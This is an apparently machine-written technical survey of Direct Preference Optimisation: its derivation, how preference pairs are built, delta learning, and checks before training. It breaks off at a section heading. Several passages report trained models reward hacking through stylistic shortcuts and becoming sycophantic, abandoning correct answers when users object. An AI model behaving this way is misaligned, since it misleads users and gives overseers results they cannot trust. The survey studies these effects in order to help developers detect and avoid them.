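# Applications of Direct Preference Optimisation to Language and Multimodal Models

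## How direct preference optimisation works

Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) is a method for training a language model on comparisons between responses. Each training example, called a preference pair, contains a prompt and two responses, one labelled as better. Training raises the probability of the better (chosen) response relative to that of the worse (rejected) one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way to fit a chat model to people's preferences. Developers have since used DPO on models that translate, write code, describe images and generate speech.

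DPO was released at a good time. According to Lambert in *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, many groups were struggling in May 2023 to build open-source versions of the RLHF pipeline, and most openly available "aligned" models had only gone through imitation training. DPO gave those groups a loss function that fits in a few lines of code, although they took until about autumn to find the right data and settings.

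### Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This product is very small for all but the shortest responses, so DPO uses its natural logarithm, the log-probability, which is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities.

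After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers address this by collecting prompts with good responses and training the model to make those responses more probable. This kind of imitation is a limited way to select behaviour. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half of all people hold, which a model should know about but not assert in half of its answers. Training on comparisons between responses addresses this problem more directly, and people often find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an expert one.

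RLHF uses the comparisons in two stages after SFT. The SFT model writes two answers to each prompt, and people choose between them. Developers then fit a reward model to these choices. It is typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs one number, the reward, for a given prompt and response. To get from choices to numbers they need an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ with rewards r(x,y₁) and r(x,y₂), it gives the probability that people prefer y₁ as

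P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x,y₁)) / [exp(r(x,y₁)) + exp(r(x,y₂))] = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters. Adding 10 to both rewards changes nothing, and DPO depends on exactly this property. Fitting the reward model means minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the data.

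In the reinforcement learning stage the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that scores rise. Left unchecked, this process can carry the model into text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse its output onto a few high-scoring answers. The objective therefore includes a penalty:

maximise the average of r(x,y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

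Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the SFT model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] over responses that π generates. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as their probabilities diverge. β sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO) became the default algorithm for this stage. It clips each update so that the model cannot move far from its previous version in one step. PPO also needs a critic, or value network, which is another model that predicts the expected score so that an update can favour responses that beat the prediction. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) lists the critic's memory use and computing time among PPO's main drawbacks. Group Relative Policy Optimisation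 (GRPO) does not use a critic. As *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it, GRPO samples several responses to the same prompt from the current model and compares each score with a baseline from the group, such as the mean.

Both algorithms can also run without a learned reward model. *Relax* (2026), a paper on a training system, defines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) as training in which the reward comes from a program, such as unit tests for code or a symbolic checker for mathematics.

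### Deriving the loss

DPO starts from the same penalised objective and solves it on paper. Since the KL divergence is itself an average over the model's responses, it can go inside the main average, and the objective becomes the average of r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation. Writing r/β as the logarithm of exp(r/β) then leaves a single log-ratio to minimise:

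average over y from π of log { π(y|x) / [π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)] }

This looks like a KL divergence between π and the expression in square brackets. It is not quite one, because the bracketed values do not sum to 1 over all responses and so do not form a probability distribution. Dividing them by their total repairs this. The total is the partition function,

Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

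which depends on the prompt, the reference model and the reward, but not on π. The objective is now a true KL divergence minus log Z(x), a term that no choice of π can alter. A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical (Gibbs' inequality), so the best possible model is

π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

The optimal model is the reference model with each response's probability reweighted according to its reward. If one response has a reward 0.1 higher than another's, the reweighting multiplies its probability relative to the other's by e (about 2.7) when β = 0.1, but by only 1.1 when β = 1.

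As a recipe this formula is of little use, since computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues instead turned it round. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β log[π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The intractable term is still there, but it is the same for every response to a given prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. When this expression replaces the reward in that model, β log Z(x) cancels:

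P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ( β log[π_opt(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log[π_opt(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)] )

The probability of a human choice now depends on two language models and on nothing else. What remains is ordinary statistical fitting: put a trainable model π_θ, with parameters θ, in the place of π_opt, and adjust θ until the observed choices are as probable as possible. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_r, the DPO loss is

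L = −log σ( β log[π_θ(y_c|x)/π_ref(y_c|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_r|x)/π_ref(y_r|x)] )

averaged over all the pairs. The quantity β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward of a response. The implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one is the reward margin, so the loss is simply −log σ(margin). It has the same form as the loss for fitting a reward model, which is why the paper's subtitle calls the language model "secretly a reward model".

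Rafailov and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives every response a probability above zero, this substitution does not restrict the rewards that training can express, because any reward function has an equivalent of this form that differs from it only by an amount that depends on the prompt. The same cancellation works for rankings of more than two responses under the Plackett–Luce model, which generalises Bradley–Terry.

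### What the gradient does

Training moves the parameters a small step at a time against the gradient of the loss. For one pair the gradient is

∇L = −β · σ(−margin) · [∇log π_θ(y_c|x) − ∇log π_θ(y_r|x)]

The bracket sets the direction of the update, and a step against the gradient pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down. The factor σ(−margin) is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the implicit rewards rank the pair the wrong way round by a wide gap, and it shrinks towards 0 as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already separates well have little further effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weight. β scales the whole step and also enters the weight through the margin.

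For one pair with β = 0.1, the trained model and the reference model are identical before the first step, so the margin is 0, the loss is log 2 = 0.693 and the weight is 0.5. If, after some training, the log-probability of the chosen response is 2 higher than under the reference model and that of the rejected response is 5 lower, the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.5, and the margin is 0.7. The loss has fallen to about 0.403 and the weight to about 0.33. The chosen response is now about 7 times as probable as before, and the rejected one about 1/150 as probable. Spread over a response of 100 tokens, though, a rise of 2 makes each token only about 2% more probable.

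| Change in chosen log-probability | Change in rejected log-probability | β | Margin | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| +2 | −5 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.33 |
| −5 | +2 | 0.1 | −0.7 | 1.103 | 0.67 |
| +2 | −5 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.030 | 0.03 |

The last row shows the effect of β. With β = 0.5, the same shift in probabilities reduces the pair's weight almost to zero, whereas with β = 0.1 the two log-probabilities would have to move apart by 35 instead of 7 for the weight to fall as low. A large β therefore keeps the model near the reference model, and a small one lets it move further away, with a greater risk of over-optimising. But β does not set a hard limit, because for a pair that always carries the same label, widening the margin always lowers the loss, though by less and less as the margin grows.

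The loss depends on the difference between two changes in log-probability relative to the reference model, one for the chosen response and one for the rejected response. It can therefore improve even while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected response's log-probability falls further. Because the loss measures changes from the reference model, it can also improve while the trained model still favours the rejected response. Suppose that in the example the reference model had given the rejected response a log-probability 10 higher than the chosen one. After a relative shift of 7, the loss would have fallen to 0.403, but the trained model would still assign the rejected response about 20 times the probability of the chosen one.

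Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, generalise from cases like this. They show that the optimum of the RLHF objective favours the chosen response only if the reference model's bias against it is smaller than the true reward gap divided by β. Where that condition fails, they argue, DPO and RLHF no longer optimise the same objective, and DPO can settle on a model that improves on the reference model but still favours the rejected response. Their remedy adds an explicit constraint to the RLHF objective. The claim that the equivalence breaks seems too strong, because the RLHF optimum also favours the rejected response in such cases, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Either way, because the reference model may be biased, a low DPO loss does not show that the trained model ranks the two responses correctly.

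### The steps common to every application

Whatever the task, developers who use DPO collect prompts, obtain two responses to each, label one as better, train the model against the reference model, and evaluate the result. Applications differ mostly in how developers carry out the middle steps.

The responses may come from the model being trained (on-policy data) or from other models or people (off-policy data). Rafailov and colleagues describe an on-policy version as the general recipe, in which developers sample both responses from the reference model and people choose between them. Even these samples become less representative of the model's output as training changes the model. In practice, developers often prefer to reuse a public dataset of responses from another model. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their own model on the chosen responses and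 use the result as the reference model, which narrows the mismatch between the data and the model's own output. Lambert advises including at least some completions from the model being trained, so that the loss acts on text that model might produce.

Preference labels can come from people, programs or AI judges. A program can supply them when the task has a checkable answer, and an AI judge, a language model that decides which of two responses is better, can supply them for almost any task. Lambert reports that most modern uses of DPO rely on labels from a strong model. The loss is computed the same way whatever the source, but training passes any systematic bias in the labeller on to the model.

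For each pair, the training step uses the log-probabilities of both responses under the trained model and the reference model. The reference model never changes, so developers can compute its log-probabilities once, store them and take that model out of memory. Lambert estimates that this cuts peak memory use by about half. By default, Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.1, batches of 64 and a learning rate that rose gradually to one millionth over the first 150 steps. For summarisation they raised β to 0.5.

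Evaluations commonly report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's response to a baseline's. A win rate of 50% means parity with that baseline, and the figure is meaningful only relative to it. Rafailov and colleagues compared their models' summaries with human-written ones, and dialogue responses with those that people had preferred in the dataset. Their judge was OpenAI's GPT-4, which saw the two candidates in random order. On summaries, it agreed with human raters about as often as they agreed with one another. It also favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, until a revised prompt asked it to consider concision as well. Rewording the judge's instructions can therefore change a win rate even when the model stays the same. The risk of a misleading win rate is greater when an AI judge with similar preferences has also labelled the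 training pairs.

### What DPO saves and what it gives up

RLHF with PPO uses up to four models: the model being trained, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. DPO uses two, and only one has to be in memory once the reference log-probabilities have been stored. DPO also generates no text during training, which saves considerable time because a model must generate a response token by token but can compute the log-probability of an existing response in a single pass. It also has fewer settings to tune. In the first experiments, on tasks including summarisation and dialogue, DPO performed about as well as PPO or better with almost no tuning.

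A drawback of DPO is that it learns only from the responses in its dataset. PPO and GRPO keep sampling from the current model, so if it develops a bad habit, the habit appears in the next batch and receives a low score, provided the reward model or checker detects it. DPO does not directly penalise a mistake that appears in no rejected response, nor does it reward an excellent answer that was never sampled. Lambert therefore expects training on fixed data to have a slightly lower performance ceiling. The dataset and β also determine in advance how far the optimal model lies from the reference model, whereas an online run can measure the KL divergence during training and adjust the penalty.

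A separate reward model can score responses to prompts that nobody has labelled, and the PPO runs in the original summarisation experiments used extra unlabelled prompts in this way. DPO has no such model, so it can use a new prompt only after a person or program has produced two responses and compared them. The standard loss also records only which response won, not by how much. A pair that separates a correct proof from nonsense counts the same as one that separates two nearly equal paragraphs, so the results depend heavily on which pairs go into the dataset.

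## Building the preference pairs

Developers can rank the two responses in a preference pair by asking people or an AI judge, or by running a program that checks answers. They can also fix the ranking in advance, by spoiling a good response or by taking the two responses from models of unequal ability. Using unequal models is very cheap and often works well on benchmarks, but it can also teach a model habits that nobody has found in the individual pairs.

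### People, AI judges and programs

Human comparison is the most direct way to learn what people prefer, and usually the most expensive. It costs less when people only choose between responses that a model has written (Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues, *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, 2024), but money, time and the annotators' knowledge still limit the scale. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) lists five public datasets with human labels, which held between about 17,000 and 118,000 pairs. Human labels are also noisy. When Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 pairs of responses, with ties allowed, any two of the students agreed on only 55% to 58% of the pairs, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing.

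UltraFeedback replaces human annotators with GPT-4. Cui and colleagues took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models, drawn at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. GPT-4 scored every response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To make the scores more consistent, the researchers gave GPT-4 a written standard for each score, showed it all four responses together and required a rationale. Any two responses to the same prompt with different scores can form a preference pair, and the dataset yields about 340,000 pairs.

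Many later pipelines work similarly. For example, Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for turning a base model into an assistant, starts from 271,000 prompts and uses GPT-4o as the judge. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that Tülu 3's labels cost about $10,000, or roughly four cents a prompt.

An AI judge is about as reliable as one human annotator on general chat. In the test with 400 pairs, GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time and with the majority of the three 68.6%. It did worse on mathematics, code and logic. There, the students' majority came close to an expert's answer key, while GPT-4 recorded too few ties and too many losses for the model under test. Cui and colleagues also warn that judges favour longer responses, particular styles and responses in certain positions in the prompt. On the same 266 comparisons, their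 models' average win rate was 67% with GPT-4 as the judge, 76% with Claude 3 Sonnet and 64% with people.

The pool of models offers some protection against these biases. Cui and colleagues included models of different sizes from the same family so that one writing style would appear in both good and bad responses. If only the best model used headings, a model trained on the pairs could learn to use headings rather than to answer well.

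Developers can label pairs automatically by sampling several responses to a prompt, checking them with unit tests or an answer key, and pairing one that passes with one that fails. Each label costs almost nothing and doesn't depend on the response's length or politeness. But the program checks only what it was written to check, so a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning usually passes. Prompts that are too easy or too hard also yield few pairs. If a model solves a problem with probability p, then k independent samples contain at least one success and one failure with probability 1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k. With four samples, this is 88% at p = 0.5 but only 19% at p = 0.95.

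Developers can build a preference pair from a single good response by deliberately corrupting a copy of it. They change a number, delete a step or add an object that the image does not show, then use the corrupted copy as the rejected response. They already know which response is better, and because the rest of the text stays the same, the pair isolates the error they want the model to avoid. Geng and colleagues suggest targeted corruptions, and light human edits of weak responses, for tasks where strong data are scarce. However, the edits may look artificial. If a language model inserts all the errors and phrases them alike, DPO may teach the trained model to avoid the phrasing but not the errors themselves.

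### Delta learning

In delta learning, a larger model writes every chosen response, a smaller model from the same family writes every rejected one, and nobody judges the individual pairs. Geng and colleagues base the method on the hypothesis that DPO learns from the difference in quality (the delta) between the two responses. They propose that a model can improve beyond the quality of the chosen response, even where imitating that response would make the model worse, as long as the chosen response is better than the rejected one in some informative way.

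Their clearest demonstration counts bold section headings. Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, wrote 5.9 headings per response on average. After SFT on responses with three headings, it wrote 4.4. After DPO on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one, it wrote 81, and made almost every word a heading. Training on reversed pairs instead lowered the average to 1.1, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged at 6.1. DPO moved the model in the direction of the difference between the two responses, far beyond either of them. This supports the hypothesis, but it also shows a risk of overshooting, because the pairs contained no information about where to stop.

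The effect on general ability is smaller but in the same direction. Geng and colleagues removed all UltraFeedback responses by models about as strong as Llama 3.2 3B or stronger, and trained the larger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the rest. SFT on the chosen responses lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, whereas DPO on the pairs instead raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. In another experiment, they trained the same model to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model. It gained 0.4 points, but lost 0.7 when they reversed the labels.

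Geng and colleagues rebuilt the Tülu 3 preference data using two small models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family instead of strong models and a GPT-4o judge. A model with 3 billion parameters wrote the chosen responses, and one with 1.5 billion wrote the rejected ones. The 8B Tülu model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks before DPO, 63.0 after training on the original data and 63.4 after training on the new pairs. Generating the chosen responses with a 3B model cut the computation for data generation to about 6% of the original, and the method needed no paid judge. When GPT-4o relabelled the pairs, it chose the 3B model's response in 80.5% of them, and training on its labels gave an average of 62.9.

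Geng and colleagues tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and had GPT-4o score the responses on a five-point scale. Benchmark results improved as the average score gap between chosen and rejected responses grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. The gain was smaller than the gap predicted when the chosen responses came from a model far weaker than the one in training. Two pairings made the model worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. Even the rejected responses therefore came from a model much stronger than the one in training, and the probabilities of both chosen and rejected responses fell during DPO. Geng and colleagues suspect that the model was learning to avoid good behaviour.

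Delta learning also helps when developers cannot assemble a diverse pool of models. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, gives this as a reason for using delta pairs to train its reasoning models, since few other models had openly readable reasoning. Further SFT on the chosen responses had hurt the reasoning models' performance, but pairing those responses with much worse ones produced a useful training signal.

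Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, here a simple classifier that labels an input according to which side of a plane it lies on. A vector describes each classifier, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that vector and the correct one. Let α₀, α_c and α_r be the cosines of this angle for the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. Training the student to prefer the better teacher's labels moves it, on average, along the difference between the two teachers' vectors (each scaled to length 1). The part of this movement that points in the correct direction is proportional to α_c − α_r, which is positive however poor both teachers are. The student improves if

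(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) − α₀N > 0

where N measures how far the difference between the teachers lines up with the student's existing errors. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, the first term is about 0.28 × 0.35, or 0.10, so N has to stay below about 0.12. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs meet this condition, because their errors are nearly perpendicular to the student's.

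The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that the teachers are random. Two language models from one family differ in systematic ways unrelated to quality, and training on hundreds of thousands of their responses reinforces the same differences each time. Even in the theorem, the student improves for only a limited number of steps before it starts to fit the teachers' errors. This is consistent with the observation in *Olmo 3* that early stopping matters for preference tuning.

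### Stylistic shortcuts

If one model writes every chosen response, any habit that sets it apart from the other model also predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, derive how well. Take a feature such as a bulleted list, which appears in a share p_c of the chosen responses and a share p_r of the rejected ones. Someone who sees only this feature can bet on the response that has it (or on the one that lacks it, if lists are more common among rejected responses) and toss a coin when the two are alike. The accuracy of this guess is

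Acc = ½ + ½|p_c − p_r|

Suppose the larger model uses lists in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. If the two are independent, only the chosen response has a list in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, only the rejected response has one in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, and the remaining 38% are ties. The guess is right in the first 56% and in half of the ties, which makes 75% of pairs, without using content. Curci and colleagues assume independence in their proof, but the difference between the two one-sided shares (56% − 6%) always equals p_c − p_r, so the formula holds without that assumption and also applies to judged datasets.

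Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not lower this accuracy, and averaging across domains can hide the problem. Suppose the larger model uses lists in 80% of its mathematics answers and 30% of its chat answers, while the smaller model uses them in 30% and 80%. With equal numbers of prompts from each domain, both models use lists 55% of the time and the overall accuracy is 50%. Within each domain it is still 75%, and a language model can easily tell mathematics from chat. In a varied pool, the model that uses more lists writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others, so the gaps partly cancel. They do not cancel if the judge favours lists, or if the better models in the pool happen to use more of them.

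Curci and colleagues kept the prompts from the preference dataset for OLMo 2 1B, a predecessor of Olmo 3, and generated new responses using only two models per dataset. Training on the original data, which had responses from many models and labels from an AI judge, raised the SFT model's average on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. Data from five model pairs lowered it by 0.14 points on average, and the best pair raised it by only 0.67. Six chat models from other families all improved when trained on the original data, but three got worse when trained on responses from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B.

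Curci and colleagues found the kind of shortcuts their formula describes. In pairs from Qwen3 and Gemma 2 models, the chosen response was longer 81% to 87% of the time, compared with 55% in the original data. Length bias cannot be the whole explanation, because pairs from OLMo 2 models lacked it and still did poorly. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier given only formatting, such as bold text and answer markers, scored 83% at separating chosen from rejected responses for one pair of models and 100% for another, where chance is 50%.

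During training, the models' implicit rewards also ranked single-pair data correctly about 27% more often than the original data, with no matching gain on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, in which a model improves on the training measure without getting better at the task. The evidence is indirect, because they did not remove the stylistic cues and retrain, and a wider gap in quality would also make pairs easier to rank.

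To test whether more generators would help, they sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores. They paired responses from different tiers and always marked the one from the higher tier as preferred. The table gives the average change in points across seven benchmarks.

| Trained model | Single pairs (average of five) | Nine models, no judge | Original data, many models and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
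| Qwen2 1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Diversity alone closed between 16% and 39% of the gap to the judged data in three models, and none of it in Mistral. Most of the improvement was on IFEval, a test of following exact instructions, where the four models gained between 2.3 and 9.1 points. Qwen1.5 4B gained the most there but lost about 3 points each in mathematics and coding. Nobody ran a judge over the same nine models' responses, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap a judge would close.

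These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng and colleagues, who raised OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0 with a single pair of Qwen 2.5 models, about the same as the 54.8 from OLMo 2's own judged dataset. Curci and colleagues did not try that pair. Most of the models they trained were smaller or already finished chat models, and their single-pair runs were so sensitive to the learning rate that they had to extend the search to lower values. Some pairs of models may differ mainly in quality and others mainly in style, in which case the choice of generators matters more than their number. Training one model on both groups' pairs would help to settle this.

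### Sycophancy from neutral data

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a model that acquired sycophantic agreement from preference pairs in which they could find no example of it. They measured sycophantic agreement by whether a model that had answered a factual question correctly switched to a wrong answer when the user objected. They used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, and 11 objections ranging from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake."

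In Olmo 3 7B Instruct, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, and was still 33% after reinforcement learning. The DPO dataset has about 260,000 pairs. In 125,000 of them, the delta pairs, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. The remaining 10,000 are longer conversations. When Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model separately on each set of 125,000, the rate was 38% with the delta pairs and 21% with the judged pairs.

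They then searched the data for the cause. Only 4% of the pairs have more than one turn. Only 11 include a factual correction by the user, and none of those has a sycophantic reply. An AI judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with the user's stance. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time, so the individual examples, if anything, discourage false agreement.

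The two teacher models' behaviour was a better guide. Blank and colleagues trained 15 versions of the model with teacher pairs from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. The log-ratio of the chosen teacher's sycophancy rate to the rejected teacher's explained 76% of the variation in the resulting models (R² = 0.76). They chose this measure because DPO's implicit reward is itself a log-ratio. Seven of the 15 versions show both the pattern and its exceptions.

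| Chosen teacher (its rate) | Rejected teacher (its rate) | Rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 21.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

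Qwen3 14B gave in to objections less often than the SFT model did (5.3% against 12.5%), yet training the SFT model to prefer Qwen3 14B's responses to those of Qwen3 0.6B tripled its rate of giving in. As in the experiment with bold headings, the trained model followed the difference between its teachers and went well past both. Training can therefore increase an unwanted trait even when the chosen teacher rarely shows it, if the rejected teacher shows it even less.

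Reversing the original labels cut the rate to 0.6%, but this is not a remedy because the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was only 39%, compared with 58% with the original labels. This was partly because the reversed model often failed to give a readable answer. The OLMo 2 pairs help to separate the effect of sycophancy from that of general ability, since the larger model is less sycophantic than the smaller one and choosing its responses did not raise the rate. The two Llama teachers fit the pattern poorly, because their rates are almost equal but the trained model's rate still rose by 9 points. Matching the teachers on this one measure therefore does not guarantee a safe dataset.

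The effect does not depend on the DPO loss or on Olmo 3. Six other losses that contrast good and bad responses produced rates between 32% and 45%, while SFT on the chosen responses alone produced 21%. Tülu 3's official DPO stage, which used judged pairs from a large pool, lowered the rate from 11% to 7%. When Blank and colleagues kept the same prompts but generated the responses with Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the rate rose to 27%.

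Filtering the pairs largely failed to reduce sycophancy, apparently because the signal is spread thinly across the whole dataset. Blank and colleagues ranked the pairs by how closely the difference in the model's activations between the two responses matched the change that DPO had caused. In earlier work on a different unwanted behaviour, removing the top 30,000 pairs by this method had eliminated 63% of the behaviour, but for sycophancy, removing up to 60,000 had little effect. Training on the 25,000 pairs that another method rated most sycophantic made the model at most 3 points more sycophantic than training on a random 25,000. The rate of sycophancy rose steadily with the amount of data, from 14% with 10,000 delta pairs to 27% with 50,000 and 31% with 75,000.

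The main figures cover only one kind of objection. When six further objections named a specific wrong answer, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, and DPO barely changed that rate. The student models all had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Several of the 11 main objections also include an instruction to correct the answer, so part of the rise could come from the model following instructions better. Even so, a model that abandons correct answers more than twice as often is less reliable.

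### Combining delta pairs and judged pairs

*Olmo 3* reports that delta pairs and judged pairs brought "mutually complementary gains" in the non-reasoning model. It also reports that a better judge is not enough. When the developers first replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 and updated the pool of models, the new judged pairs didn't improve the model and even hurt it. The version they kept takes into account the gap between the two responses.

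This finding is compatible with the results of Curci and colleagues, who tested single pairs of models alone rather than as half of a mixture. It is also compatible with the sycophancy results, because the benchmarks in *Olmo 3* cover areas such as mathematics, code, knowledge and instruction-following, but not whether a model holds on to a correct answer. The full mixture produced a sycophancy rate of 32%, compared with 21% for the judged pairs and 38% for the delta pairs. The judged half seems to have reduced the effect without removing it, so a developer who looked only at benchmark averages would keep the delta pairs and miss the increase in sycophancy. On present evidence, delta pairs are a useful supplement to judged ones, preferably with several models on each side, but relying on them alone is risky.

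### Checks before training

A developer can find many of these problems before the main training run. The simplest check is to count how often each generator wrote the chosen and the rejected response. If one model wrote nearly all the chosen responses, the dataset has the same weakness as one built from a single pair of generators, even if its prompts are varied. It also helps to have people or a second judge relabel a few hundred pairs, with the order of the responses swapped, and to measure agreement separately for each type of task. Low agreement in mathematics or code suggests that a program should supply those labels.

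The formula from Curci and colleagues gives a quick test for style. For length, lists, headings, bold text and answer markers, the developer compares the shares among chosen and rejected responses within each domain. A small classifier trained only on such features can catch combinations that single features miss, provided that both responses to a prompt are kept together in either the training or the test data. A high score helps the developer choose which pairs to read first, but it does not prove harm, because some formatting belongs in a good answer.

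Developers need to check the quality of the responses against the model that will learn from them. Morimura and colleagues have that model answer each prompt and drop the pair if a reward model scores the new answer above the chosen response. On a dialogue dataset of mixed quality, this raised the win rate against the SFT model from 54% to 63%. However, the filter would discard many of the weak pairs that worked for Geng and colleagues. Morimura and colleagues also built their better data by choosing the best of 16 sampled responses instead of the best of two. This both improves the chosen response and widens the gap within each pair, so their experiments do not separate the two effects. They also used models of at most 2.8 billion parameters. A cautious developer would score a sample of pairs for both the gap and the chosen response's quality, and use the filter only if a trial run supports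 it.

Prompts that overlap with the evaluation sets must be removed, or the benchmark scores will be unreliable. The filter in *Olmo 3* searches for shared eight-token sequences and flags a test item when at least half of it matches a training example.

For traits that cannot be detected by reading the responses, the best available check is to test the models that wrote them. The developer runs the same evaluations of sycophancy, refusals and other sensitive behaviour on each model, then averages the results separately for the chosen and rejected sides, weighted by the number of pairs each model supplied. A large ratio between the two averages is a warning even when both rates are low. The developer should then do a trial run, with the same evaluations before and after, that is large enough to show a clear change. With 10,000 delta pairs, the sycophancy rate that Blank and colleagues measured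 had risen by less than 2 points, which a developer could easily mistake for noise.

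## General chat assistants

Developers first used DPO widely on chat assistants and built most of the preference datasets described above for that purpose. DPO is now so common that *WildTrace* (2026), a paper on detecting training data, lists it with SFT and reinforcement learning as the three usual methods after pre-training. It nearly always raises a model's chat scores, often by a lot, but affects scores on knowledge tests much less. The two effects are easy to confuse when a developer reports only an average score.

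### Measuring chat quality

Most requests to a chat assistant have no single correct answer, so the usual benchmarks rely on an AI judge. MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a fixed follow-up, in eight areas such as writing, roleplay, mathematics and coding. GPT-4 rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the score is the average. AlpacaEval has 805 questions without follow-ups. GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and the score is the tested model's win rate.

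By late 2023 the best open models were winning more than 90% of these comparisons, which made them hard to tell apart. AlpacaEval 2 therefore uses a stronger baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. Developers usually report its win rates with a correction for GPT-4's preference for longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's choices from the model, the difficulty of the instruction and the difference in length between the two answers, then sets the length term to zero and recomputes the win rate. This length-controlled win rate estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. A model can still gain from other features the judge likes, such as headings or a confident tone.

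For knowledge and accuracy, developers use questions with fixed answers, such as MMLU or the school mathematics problems in GSM8K.

### Zephyr and Tülu 2

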